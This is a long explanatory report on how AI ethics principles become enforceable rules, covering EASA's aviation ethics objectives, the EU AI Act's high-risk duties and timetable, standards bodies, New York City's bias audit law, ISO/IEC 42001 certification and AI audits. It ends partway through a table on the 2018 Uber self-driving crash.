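Safety requirements contain moral choices too, such as aviation's line between a failure that kills one passenger and a failure that kills two. But people mostly agree on the harm to prevent: passengers, pilots, airlines and manufacturers all want to avoid crashes, and they argue mainly about how much to spend on doing so. Making an aircraft safer for one passenger also seldom makes it more dangerous for another. In hiring, by contrast, a company with a fixed number of interviews can't give one to somebody without refusing it to somebody else.

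Failures of fairness are also harder to see. Investigators can count crashes, and British regulators used the accident rate to work out how rare a catastrophic failure should be. Nobody has a similar count of unfair rejections of job applicants. Most of the people affected don't know that a program misjudged them, and an employer may disagree that it did.

Other values vary in how closely they resemble safety. A company can promise to delete applications after six months, or to tell every rejected applicant the main reason within two weeks, and testers can check both. People might still disagree about whether six months is too long, but shortening the period doesn't make privacy worse by some other measure. Autonomy is harder, because Porter and colleagues leave open what counts as an undue constraint on it. A regulator can also narrow a value to the part that matters in its own field, as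 EASA did with fairness, but other regulators must then handle the rest.

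## How did Europe's aviation regulator write AI ethics into its rules?

When EASA adapted the European expert group's principles for aviation, it narrowed fairness to the part that affects safety. It treated the other principles similarly, turning some into engineering objectives and leaving others to different authorities.

EASA started from the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), the expert group's 2020 set of questions on its seven headings. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes ALTAI as a voluntary self-assessment tool. EASA reworded some of the questions for its 2024 concept paper on machine learning and linked them to its own engineering objectives in a 27-page annex.

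### The eight objectives

EASA also wrote eight ethics objectives for applicants, the companies that seek its approval. The right-hand column below summarises the "anticipated means of compliance", the methods and evidence EASA expected to accept.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | How the applicant could comply |
|---|---|---|
| ET-01 | Carry out an ethics assessment of any system that uses machine learning | Work through the seven ALTAI headings, as adapted by EASA |
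| ET-02 | Ensure the system bears no risk of causing overreliance, attachment or addictive behaviour, or of manipulating users | Test whether users can still oversee the system; EASA considers systems with these risks unacceptable |
| ET-03 | Comply with data protection law | Involve the company's data protection officer and keep a record, such as an impact assessment |
| ET-04 | Avoid unfair bias in data and models, as far as it could harm performance and safety | Make developers aware of bias through a policy, procedures or guidance |
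| ET-05 | Tell users that they are dealing with AI and whether it records their personal data | Put the information in the manual or the system itself |
| ET-06 | Analyse and reduce harm to the environment and human health over the system's whole life | Examine energy use, emissions, noise, health effects and whether the system could increase air traffic |
| ET-07 | Identify the new skills users need and close gaps in training | Compare old and new working practices, then provide training and mentoring on the job |
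| ET-08 | Assess whether users could lose existing skills, and prevent it | Provide regular practice and test whether users remain proficient |

ET-02 makes the vague concern about overreliance more precise. EASA accepts that pilots will rely on a useful system, and calls this overreliance only when they can no longer oversee the system. For example, if a system suggests radio frequencies, testers could make it suggest some wrong ones and count how many the pilots notice.

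However, ET-02 gives no pass mark for such a test. Its standard is "no risk", which is stricter than aviation's limit for catastrophic failures and probably impossible to meet, because any reliable aid will make some users less attentive. A usable requirement would state how many wrong frequencies pilots may miss.

The suggested evidence for ET-04 is even weaker, because a company could run a course on bias for its developers without measuring how its system treats people. The objectives on skills are easier to check because airlines and air traffic control organisations already train their staff and test their proficiency.

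### What happened to each principle

EASA considered that applicants would answer all the ALTAI questions on robustness and transparency by meeting its engineering objectives. It made robustness part of safety assessment, information security and learning assurance. It treated transparency as explainability, which covers what a pilot needs to know during a flight and what engineers and accident investigators need to know afterwards.

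This strengthened both principles somewhat, because applicants have to produce evidence for them. But it also narrowed transparency. The explanations are for people who operate, build or investigate the system, and ET-05 covers only its users. Passengers would not learn from either whether AI helped land their aircraft.

EASA also put most of the questions on human oversight into the engineering and human factors objectives. For privacy, it relied on existing data protection law and postponed guidance on who owns and may use training data. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, goes further. It argues that companies should use pilots' data only with their collective consent, never use it to punish them, and share any commercial benefit with them.

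The regulator narrowed fairness the most, because ET-04 covers unfairness only when it could affect safety. If a speech recognition system for air traffic control misunderstands pilots with certain accents, ET-04 covers it because the error is unfair to those pilots and could also cause an accident. ET-04 doesn't cover an airline's scheduling program that gives parents worse shifts if their performance doesn't suffer.

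The instructions on fairness also don't cover applicants who find discrimination that has nothing to do with safety. Applicants who find no effect on fairness or diversity should record that result, and those who find an effect relevant to safety should work through the ALTAI questions.

EASA kept the environmental part of societal wellbeing, which fits its existing work on aircraft noise and emissions. It said that assessing answers to questions about jobs, society and democracy was outside its remit, and expected another European or national authority to do it. Its engineering objectives for accountability covered audits and risk management, and it considered other accountability questions outside its remit. None of the eight objectives requires an applicant to name who will answer for a failure.

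This division is defensible because EASA's staff are experts in aviation, and a data protection authority is better qualified to judge a privacy complaint. The agency also published a diagram of the questions it expected other authorities to handle, which is more honest than approving a system as "ethical" after checking only part of it. But EASA can't make those authorities examine a particular system, so an aircraft could pass every aviation check before anyone has considered the remaining questions.

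### Changes in the 2025 proposal

EASA turned its guidance into draft specifications in November 2025, in a proposal called NPA 2025-07. Waller's presentation *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* summarised the ethics provisions for aviation officials. A second presentation by Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, showed what had happened to some of the earlier objectives.

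| Subject | 2024 concept paper | 2025 proposal, according to Waller |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics assessment | Required for any machine-learning system | Kept, to identify risks that the system introduces |
| Unfair bias | Avoid it as far as it could harm performance and safety | Avoid it during operations, with no mention of performance or safety |
| Attachment, addiction and manipulation | No risk of any of them | Kept for Level 2 systems, which work with a person who oversees them |
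| Overreliance | An ethics objective | Moved to human factors |
| Telling users about the AI | An ethics objective | Moved to explainability |
| New skills and loss of skills | Two ethics objectives | Apparently moved to human factors |
| Social acceptability | No objective of its own | Level 2 systems and their planned use must not have "socially unacceptable characteristics" |

The most important change concerns unfair bias. If the specifications follow Waller's wording, an applicant could no longer dismiss discrimination by arguing that it doesn't make flying more dangerous. Slides often shorten legal text, so the missing words may still be in the specifications. But EASA gave a similarly broad description in September 2026, when it told aviation authorities to consider fairness where AI influences safety-related decisions or uses sensitive personal data.

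The EU's AI Act probably explains the change. Waller's slides quote the Act's data rule, which requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. ET-04 covered only bias that could affect health and safety.

The new provision on "socially unacceptable characteristics" is less precise than what came before. Passengers, pilots and airlines may disagree about what is acceptable, and the wording gives testers nothing to measure. EASA would need to specify whose opinion counts and how an applicant should determine it.

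Waller's list of ethics provisions leaves out personal data and the environment, although both appear in the second presentation. Omitting personal data would make little difference, because companies have to obey data protection law anyway, but omitting the environmental analysis would matter more, especially the question of whether more efficient AI could lead to more flights.

### The 2026 concept paper

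EASA announced no changes to the ethics objectives when it released the proposed third issue of its concept paper in June 2026.

The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) explains the paper's opening chapters. Applicants must complete the full ethics assessment however minor the system's function, but the engineering and human factors requirements are less demanding for less critical systems. Moving the requirement on overreliance from ethics to human factors could therefore weaken it for minor functions, even if its wording stays the same.

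Adding Level 3 systems, which need little or no human involvement, also makes human oversight harder to define. The paper offers two forms. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system sends an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate automated system monitors in place of a human. EASA intends both to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight.

Automated monitoring is "human" oversight only in a very loose sense. A person overseeing a system can decide that its instructions are wrong for the situation, but an automated monitor can do this only if its designers anticipated the problem. The monitor might well detect a fault sooner than a tired operator would, though.

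*ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), which ECA wrote with the international federation of pilots' associations, calls for humans to keep full control and accountability in all operations. ECA also opposes giving AI even limited authority over safety-critical operations at present, which would rule out some Level 2 systems. Pilots have an interest in protecting their jobs as well as their passengers, but their argument about accountability doesn't depend on protecting jobs.

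The dispute may not affect airline passengers for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expected no approvals of Level 2 systems, or of Level 3 systems that people can override, before 2035. For systems that nobody can override, the expected date was 2050.

The third issue would also let a special EASA board lower a system's required assurance level by one grade if the system produces a clear net safety benefit, though not for the most catastrophic failure conditions or below a set minimum. Certification has traditionally focused on what happens when equipment fails and given no credit for accidents the equipment prevents. Counting prevented accidents makes sense, but an applicant could exaggerate an uncertain benefit to do less checking.

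### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take those requirements into account. Manufacturers would then deal with their usual aviation authorities, without a separate approval under the Act.

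EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the plan for the new rules, divides the work into four tasks. The agency would write a general framework, add guidance on how to comply, adapt the rules for the areas covered by Article 108, and then adapt them for other areas, such as airports. The document lists 17 sets of regulations that may need amending, on subjects from drones to ground handling.

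EASA considered adding a separate section called "Part AI" to the aviation rules, but told national authorities in November 2025 that it had dropped the idea, according to its *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025). It chose detailed specifications instead, describing this as a "soft law approach" that would be more flexible and let it use existing aviation procedures.

Although the specifications are soft law, manufacturers may find them harder to ignore than a voluntary ethics code. A company that ignores a voluntary code can still sell its product, whereas an aircraft manufacturer needs approval before its aircraft can carry passengers. If EASA applies the specifications when deciding on approval, applicants will have a strong reason to follow them or to show that another method is as good. The ethics provisions would get their force more from this decision than from their wording, which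 remains vague in places.

That force applies only where the aviation rules do. Article 108 covers airworthiness, drones and air traffic management. EASA was working with the European Commission to add other areas, including the continuing airworthiness of aircraft in service, because the AI Act would otherwise apply there in full. An airline's program for assigning shifts does not clearly fall within any of the three original areas, so the broader wording on bias might not help the parents in the earlier example.

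National authorities raised practical concerns at the same meeting. Spain worried about the workload for its authority and the need to train inspectors. Cyprus suggested that rules ready in 2027 might already be out of date. EASA replied that it was trying to work faster and was issuing special conditions for current AI technology in the meantime.

The first proposal was open for comment for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace. In its September 2026 summary of recent work, EASA listed that proposal and the new concept paper, but not the second proposal it had planned for 2026. EASA's ethics provisions were still drafts at that point.

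### What aviation professionals thought

EASA also surveyed 231 aviation professionals who worked with AI or expected it to affect their jobs (Berlenga, 2025, *Ethics for AI in Aviation*). For each of eight hypothetical scenarios, they rated their comfort, their trust in the system and their willingness to accept it on a scale from 1 to 7.

The average score across all scenarios and all three questions was 4.4. Comfort averaged 4.58, acceptance 4.34 and trust 4.28. For six of the scenarios, EASA also asked whether there should be regulation. The percentages below come from Waller.

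| What the AI does | Average rating | Wanted regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors a pilot's body to measure workload | 4.18 | 93.1% |
| Takes over and abandons a difficult landing | 4.46 | Not asked |
| Helps decide whether an aircraft is fit to fly | 4.36 | Not asked |
| Allocates airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 | 80.5% |
| Assigns crew to flights using personal data | 4.56 | 82.7% |
| Recognises speech in voice communications | 4.43 | 87.9% |
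| Replaces an air traffic controller's role, so that skills may fade | Lowest of the eight (3.62 for comfort) | 89.2% |
| Works in a team with an air traffic controller | 4.71 | 98.3% |

An average of 4.4 is only slightly above the midpoint of 4. Berlenga interprets it as uncertainty, but it could also result from some people liking a scenario and others strongly disliking it. There was some firm opposition, since 171 of the 231 respondents (74%) gave at least one scenario an acceptance score of 3 or lower.

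EASA asked these people why, and split their answers into 2,395 points. About 30% concerned the AI system itself, 28% its effects on the people using it, 11% the use of their data, and only 6% a threat to aviation safety. The first group includes doubts about how well the system performs, so the 6% understates the concern about safety. But many objections were about privacy, jobs and unfairness, which EASA's 2024 objectives largely left to other authorities or considered only where they affected safety.

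In the scenario about responsibility and accountability when people work with AI, 98.3% of respondents wanted regulation, but EASA had written no ethics objective on the subject. Respondents placed the most responsibility on the organisation that deploys the system and the least on the person using it. Berlenga noted that the agency needed to consider the subject further in the third issue of the concept paper.

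The sample limits how much EASA can conclude from these results. EASA recruited respondents through its own AI community and online channels, so people interested in AI or in EASA's work were more likely to take part. People who already follow a regulator may also favour regulation more than most. About 80% of respondents were men, 78% described themselves as senior, and 17% worked for national aviation authorities.

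The scenarios probably influenced the answers too. The air traffic control scenario drew attention to the loss of skills, so its low rating may not apply to every automated system in a control tower. The survey closed in January 2024, before EASA published the eight objectives, so respondents were not judging them.

The survey did not include passengers, although they bear much of the risk. Berlenga reported that EASA planned a second survey for the general public.

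## Which AI ethics principles are legally binding, and who checks?

Outside aviation, the European Union's AI Act makes several common principles legally binding, including fairness, human oversight and robustness. Its most detailed duties cover "high-risk" AI, which includes tools for choosing job applicants, scoring loans and ranking emergency patients. These duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and for most of these uses the developer will check its own compliance.

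New York City has enforced a much narrower law since July 2023. It requires independent audits of some hiring tools, but few employers have published an audit.

### From principles to legal duties

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first, listed in Annex III, covers sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The second is AI in products, such as medical devices and lifts, that already have their own EU safety laws, if the AI affects safety and the product needs an outside assessment.

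Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The European Commission publishes the current wording of *Article 9* (risk management), *Article 10* (data), *Article 14* (human oversight) and *Article 15* (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity).

| Principle | What the provider must do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
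| Fairness | Use sufficiently representative data, and look for and correct biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination | Which measure of fairness to use, and how large a difference is too large |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | How many of the system's mistakes people must catch |
| Robustness | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy in the instructions | What level is appropriate |

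These duties are more specific than the principles behind them. A provider has to set its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. It also has to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then use other controls for the risks that remain. Boeing's own instructions set a similar order, but its engineers did not follow it with MCAS.

However, the Act doesn't set the thresholds. It requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" without specifying who should judge or by what measure. Aviation regulators attached a number to each grade of failure, but the Act has no equivalent.

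The duty on human oversight, for example, requires the provider of the hospital program that ranks emergency patients to enable nurses to override its rankings and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. An override button and a warning in the manual might satisfy that wording, even if tired nurses still accept most bad rankings.

The Act is more precise about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which an inspector could easily check. But the rule doesn't apply to police, border or asylum authorities if applying it would be disproportionate under the law, and a false match by one of these authorities could lead to someone being wrongly detained.

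*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

The law has gone further than the ethics codes in settling one conflict between fairness and privacy. A company may need to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether its hiring tool discriminates, but data protection law restricts the use of this information. The AI Act lets the tool's provider use it if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. The provider must limit access to the data, keep it from other parties, delete it after correcting the bias, and record why it was needed. A 2026 amendment extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI, but did not require them to look for bias.

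### The new timetable

That amendment was part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation also postponed the high-risk duties and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them would have applied. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current dates.

| Rules | Date they apply | Original date |
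|---|---|---|
| First bans on particular practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties, with a short delay for some existing systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

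The official reasons for the delay were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. Companies would have had to comply without detailed guidance, at a higher cost than legislators had expected.

Older systems may be exempt from the high-risk requirements for much longer. A company that has sold even one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Most AI developers update their products often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives them a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

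### Standards that supply the detail

Providers are supposed to find the missing detail in harmonised standards. The European Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. National standards bodies and other interested parties comment on each draft, and a formal vote normally follows. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the published standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

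The listing creates a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal duties it covers. As with DO-178C, the aviation software standard, companies can comply in another way, but they must then show that they meet those duties. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* calls the standards voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty".

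The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, and they missed their deadline of August 2025. That October they adopted a faster procedure, which lets them publish a draft without the formal vote if the response to it is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the procedure as exceptional and temporary.

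One of the main standards, EN 18286, is now finished. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work to comply with the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. These steps alone do not create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission still has to review and list the standard.

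CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May as a draft standard. Luxembourg's official quality website, Portail Qualité, lists 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in development, including the risk standard and a framework for trustworthy AI. A provider can therefore use a finished standard to set up its quality department, but doesn't yet have one for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

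The published documents also include a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The standard may help create the shared professional norms that Mittelstadt found missing in 2019, though it doesn't license anyone to practise.

### Should standards committees decide questions about rights?

Critics object that this system leaves moral and political decisions to technical committees. For example, the Act requires "sufficiently representative" data, and the committee writing a standard may have to define what is sufficient. Statisticians can estimate how a tool's errors change with the amount of data from a minority group, but someone still has to decide how many extra errors are acceptable for that group.

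Companies have a strong position in these committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. Large companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings, which few charities or trade unions can afford. According to the European Ombudsman, a complainant questioned the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the committee's mix of experts.

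Defenders reply that the committees can revise their standards and that regulators make the final decision. CEN-CENELEC points out that all stakeholders can comment on a draft, and promises that JTC 21 will start work on the next version as soon as it publishes the first. The Commission can refuse to list a standard that falls short of the law, and the Act also lets it adopt "common specifications" in place of standards.

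The Commission's power to refuse a standard is the stronger part of this reply, but it is less useful against a standard that avoids the difficult question, for instance by telling companies to choose a measure of fairness and write down their reasons. Such a standard might still fit the Act's wording. The Commission may also hesitate to reject a standard because the European Parliament and the Council have already postponed the high-risk duties once, partly because standards were lacking. The promise of revision is weaker. Under the faster procedure, a rights group's objection may have to wait for the second version, and by then companies will have built their systems around the first.

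### Who checks before a system goes on sale?

Who checks an AI system depends on its type. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the original rules on conformity assessment, which the Omnibus has since changed for regulated products. Where the Act requires an outside check, a "notified body" usually carries it out. This is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess products.

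| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if it doesn't or if the standards don't exist | A notified body |
| The other seven areas in Annex III, such as hiring and education | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law |

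New standards could reduce outside checking. Providers of biometric systems will need a notified body to assess their systems until the Commission lists standards for them or adopts common specifications. After that, a provider that fully follows those standards or specifications can do the assessment itself.

Nobody outside the company has to examine the evidence for a hiring tool before it goes on sale. Authorities can inspect the tool later and punish its provider, but by then it may have rejected thousands of people. Boeing's employees also assessed their own company's evidence, but they made their findings on behalf of the FAA, which could take the work back.

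The hospital program would probably face a stricter check. Annex III covers ranking emergency patients, so the provider would normally do its own assessment. But if the program also counts as a medical device, the Omnibus requires the provider to follow the medical device procedure, and EU law requires a notified body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

The airline program that gives parents worse shifts might also fall under Annex III as an employment tool if it assigns work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. The parents would then have some protection that aviation rules might not give them, though the provider would assess its own program.

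The practical argument for self-assessment is that few notified bodies have expertise in AI. Requiring an outside check for every hiring tool could delay useful products, with little benefit if the assessors were inexperienced. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

Providers must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system keeps learning in use, changes that its provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This is more permissive than EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, which covered only models that developers freeze before approval.

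A provider can decide that its system isn't high-risk, even if its use is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, as long as the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights. Before selling the system, the provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

### Penalties

National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk duties. The Commission's AI Office will enforce them for some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documents they need through the responsible authority.

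The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.99-101* summarises the maximum fines:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice
- €15 million or 3% for most other breaches
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or incomplete information

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized ones. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million for breaking the rules on human oversight, while one with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €300,000. The AI Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate or correct a breach.

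These penalties are serious compared with those in AI ethics codes, most of which have none. Whether they change companies' behaviour will depend on how often authorities find breaches, and New York's experience suggests that breaches may be hard to find.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws to require independent audits of algorithms for bias, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. It covers automated tools that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that employers can't use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

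The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each race and gender category, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). This ratio is the category's selection rate divided by that of the category with the highest rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish one like the 0.76 in the earlier hiring example and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

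To test compliance, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools played too small a part in hiring to count. The law leaves that decision to the employer, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or has ignored the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, and only ratios below that level are usually treated as a warning. Employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

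The city's inspectors also had trouble enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance.

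According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department found breaches especially hard to identify when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. Job applicants can't fill this gap by complaining, because they often don't know that a tool has screened them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

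The penalties were also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation. Larger fines alone would not have solved the problem, because the department rarely found violators.

The EU's approach has one clear advantage over New York's because a European provider that considers itself exempt must document and register that decision. Inspectors can look for those records, though they could still find it hard to identify a company that does neither.

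### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

Companies can also seek certification voluntarily. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The certificate therefore applies to the organisation and not to any product.

To earn a certificate, an organisation must define which of its activities the management system covers and assign responsibilities. It must also assess the risks of its AI and how that AI could affect people, choose controls, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside certification body first reviews the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller check each year.

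This can help with the problems that ethics staff described in earlier interviews, such as unclear responsibility and a lack of support from managers. But the standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum impact ratio. The maker of the hiring tool could follow an excellent procedure for assessing bias, decide that a ratio of 0.76 is acceptable, and keep its certificate.

A buyer should therefore ask which parts of the company the certificate covers and separately request test results for the product. The certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European committee wrote EN 18286 specifically for the Act's quality management requirements, but that standard also covers how the provider works.

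### Internal and independent audits

An audit of a particular AI system can come closer to testing the product. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, set out a method for doing this inside a company in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), borrowing from aerospace, medicine and finance. For the hiring tool, their five stages might work like this:

1. Scoping: the auditors compare the plan for the tool with the company's principles and ask whom it could harm.
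2. Mapping: they find out who is responsible for each part and interview the people involved.
3. Collecting documents: they gather records of the training data, the model and the design decisions.
4. Testing: they measure how the tool treats different groups, try to make it fail, and rank the failures by severity and likelihood.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles, agree on repairs with the developers, and help managers decide whether to launch the tool.

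Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues argued in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (2021) that outside auditors should check highly automated systems. The audits would cover a risk assessment made in advance, an audit trail of the system's operation, and compliance with the laws of each place where it operates. The audit trail serves the same purpose as Shneiderman's flight recorder, but someone outside the company examines the records.

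| | Internal audit | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually code, data and early designs | Whatever the law or the contract provides |
| Timing | During development, when changes are cheapest | Often after the main design decisions |
| Independence | Auditors work for the company | Auditors work elsewhere but may want repeat business |
| Who pays | The company | Usually also the company |
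| Who sees the results | The company decides | The public or a regulator, if the law requires it |

Internal auditors are better placed than independent ones to prevent harm, because they can change a design before anyone uses it. But managers can overrule them in private, as they often overruled the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed. Independent auditors can give outsiders grounds for trust, but only if they see enough of the system to find its faults. The two kinds of audit work best together, because the outside auditor can check the internal team's records.

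New York's law shows that requiring auditors to be independent isn't enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same tool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the problems with these audits. Their company sells auditing software, so they have practical experience but also a commercial interest in how cities write such laws.

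Before the EU adopted the AI Act, the British think tank Chatham House called the arrangements for outside audits "skeletal" and warned that nothing ensured companies would act on the findings. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes modelling such audits on financial ones, in which the auditor checks a company against criteria that others have already agreed. That would make the results more consistent, but the company would usually still choose and pay its auditor, which gives auditors a reason to avoid a reputation for strictness.

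The AI Act has the same weakness for most outside assessments, because a provider can normally choose any notified body. Under the Omnibus, however, if a system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment, the provider still pays, but the Commission appoints the notified body and can dismiss it for inadequate work. The provider therefore cannot choose a lenient assessor. This rule will cover few systems, because most high-risk uses need no outside assessment and other authorities generally supervise AI in regulated products.

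## What should happen when an AI system causes harm?

Checks before a product goes on sale always miss some faults, so aviation also has ways to learn from accidents and near misses. Separate organisations find the causes, collect reports of mistakes, order repairs and decide who must pay. AI has versions of most of these arrangements, but many are new, voluntary or limited to a few kinds of system, and they are least useful for harms that nobody notices.

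### Why aviation separates learning from blame

ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, maintains the international rules on accident investigation in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under these rules, investigators' only purpose is to prevent further accidents. They don't apportion blame or liability, and any court case must be separate from their work. The rules require this separation because a pilot who expects investigators to help a prosecutor has a strong motive to say nothing.

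In the United States the investigator is the NTSB, an independent federal agency. Its report on a fatal crash in Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains that its investigations have "no adverse parties" and that nobody can use its reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages. A court can still hear evidence about the same events.

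| Task | Who does it in the United States | How it stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| Find the causes of an accident | NTSB | It can't punish anyone or order repairs |
| Collect reports of mistakes and near misses | NASA | It removes names before sharing the reports |
| Order repairs | FAA | It doesn't lead the accident investigation |
| Decide on punishment and compensation | Courts | They reach their own conclusions from the evidence |

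Investigators rely heavily on recorders. An airliner carries one for flight data and another for cockpit audio. US law bars the NTSB from publishing the audio, which makes it easier for pilots to accept a microphone that is always on.

Most mistakes don't end in a crash, so investigators never see them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

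The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone who has broken the rules in the previous five years.

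These limits are based on "just culture", the principle that people can report honest mistakes without punishment but are not excused for recklessness or deliberate violations. European aviation law has included this principle since 2015. Applying it requires someone to judge which mistakes were honest, and pilots and prosecutors may disagree.

Because the NTSB is separate from the FAA and doesn't write its rules, it can criticise the FAA freely but can only recommend changes. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair every aircraft of a type, but it may decide not to. If the FAA doesn't act, the courts may not make up for it, as the prosecutions over the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

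### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB investigated the crash much as it would an air accident. The car had recorded its sensor data and video of the operator, so investigators could reconstruct the last few seconds in detail.

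| Seconds before impact | What the system classified Herzberg as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
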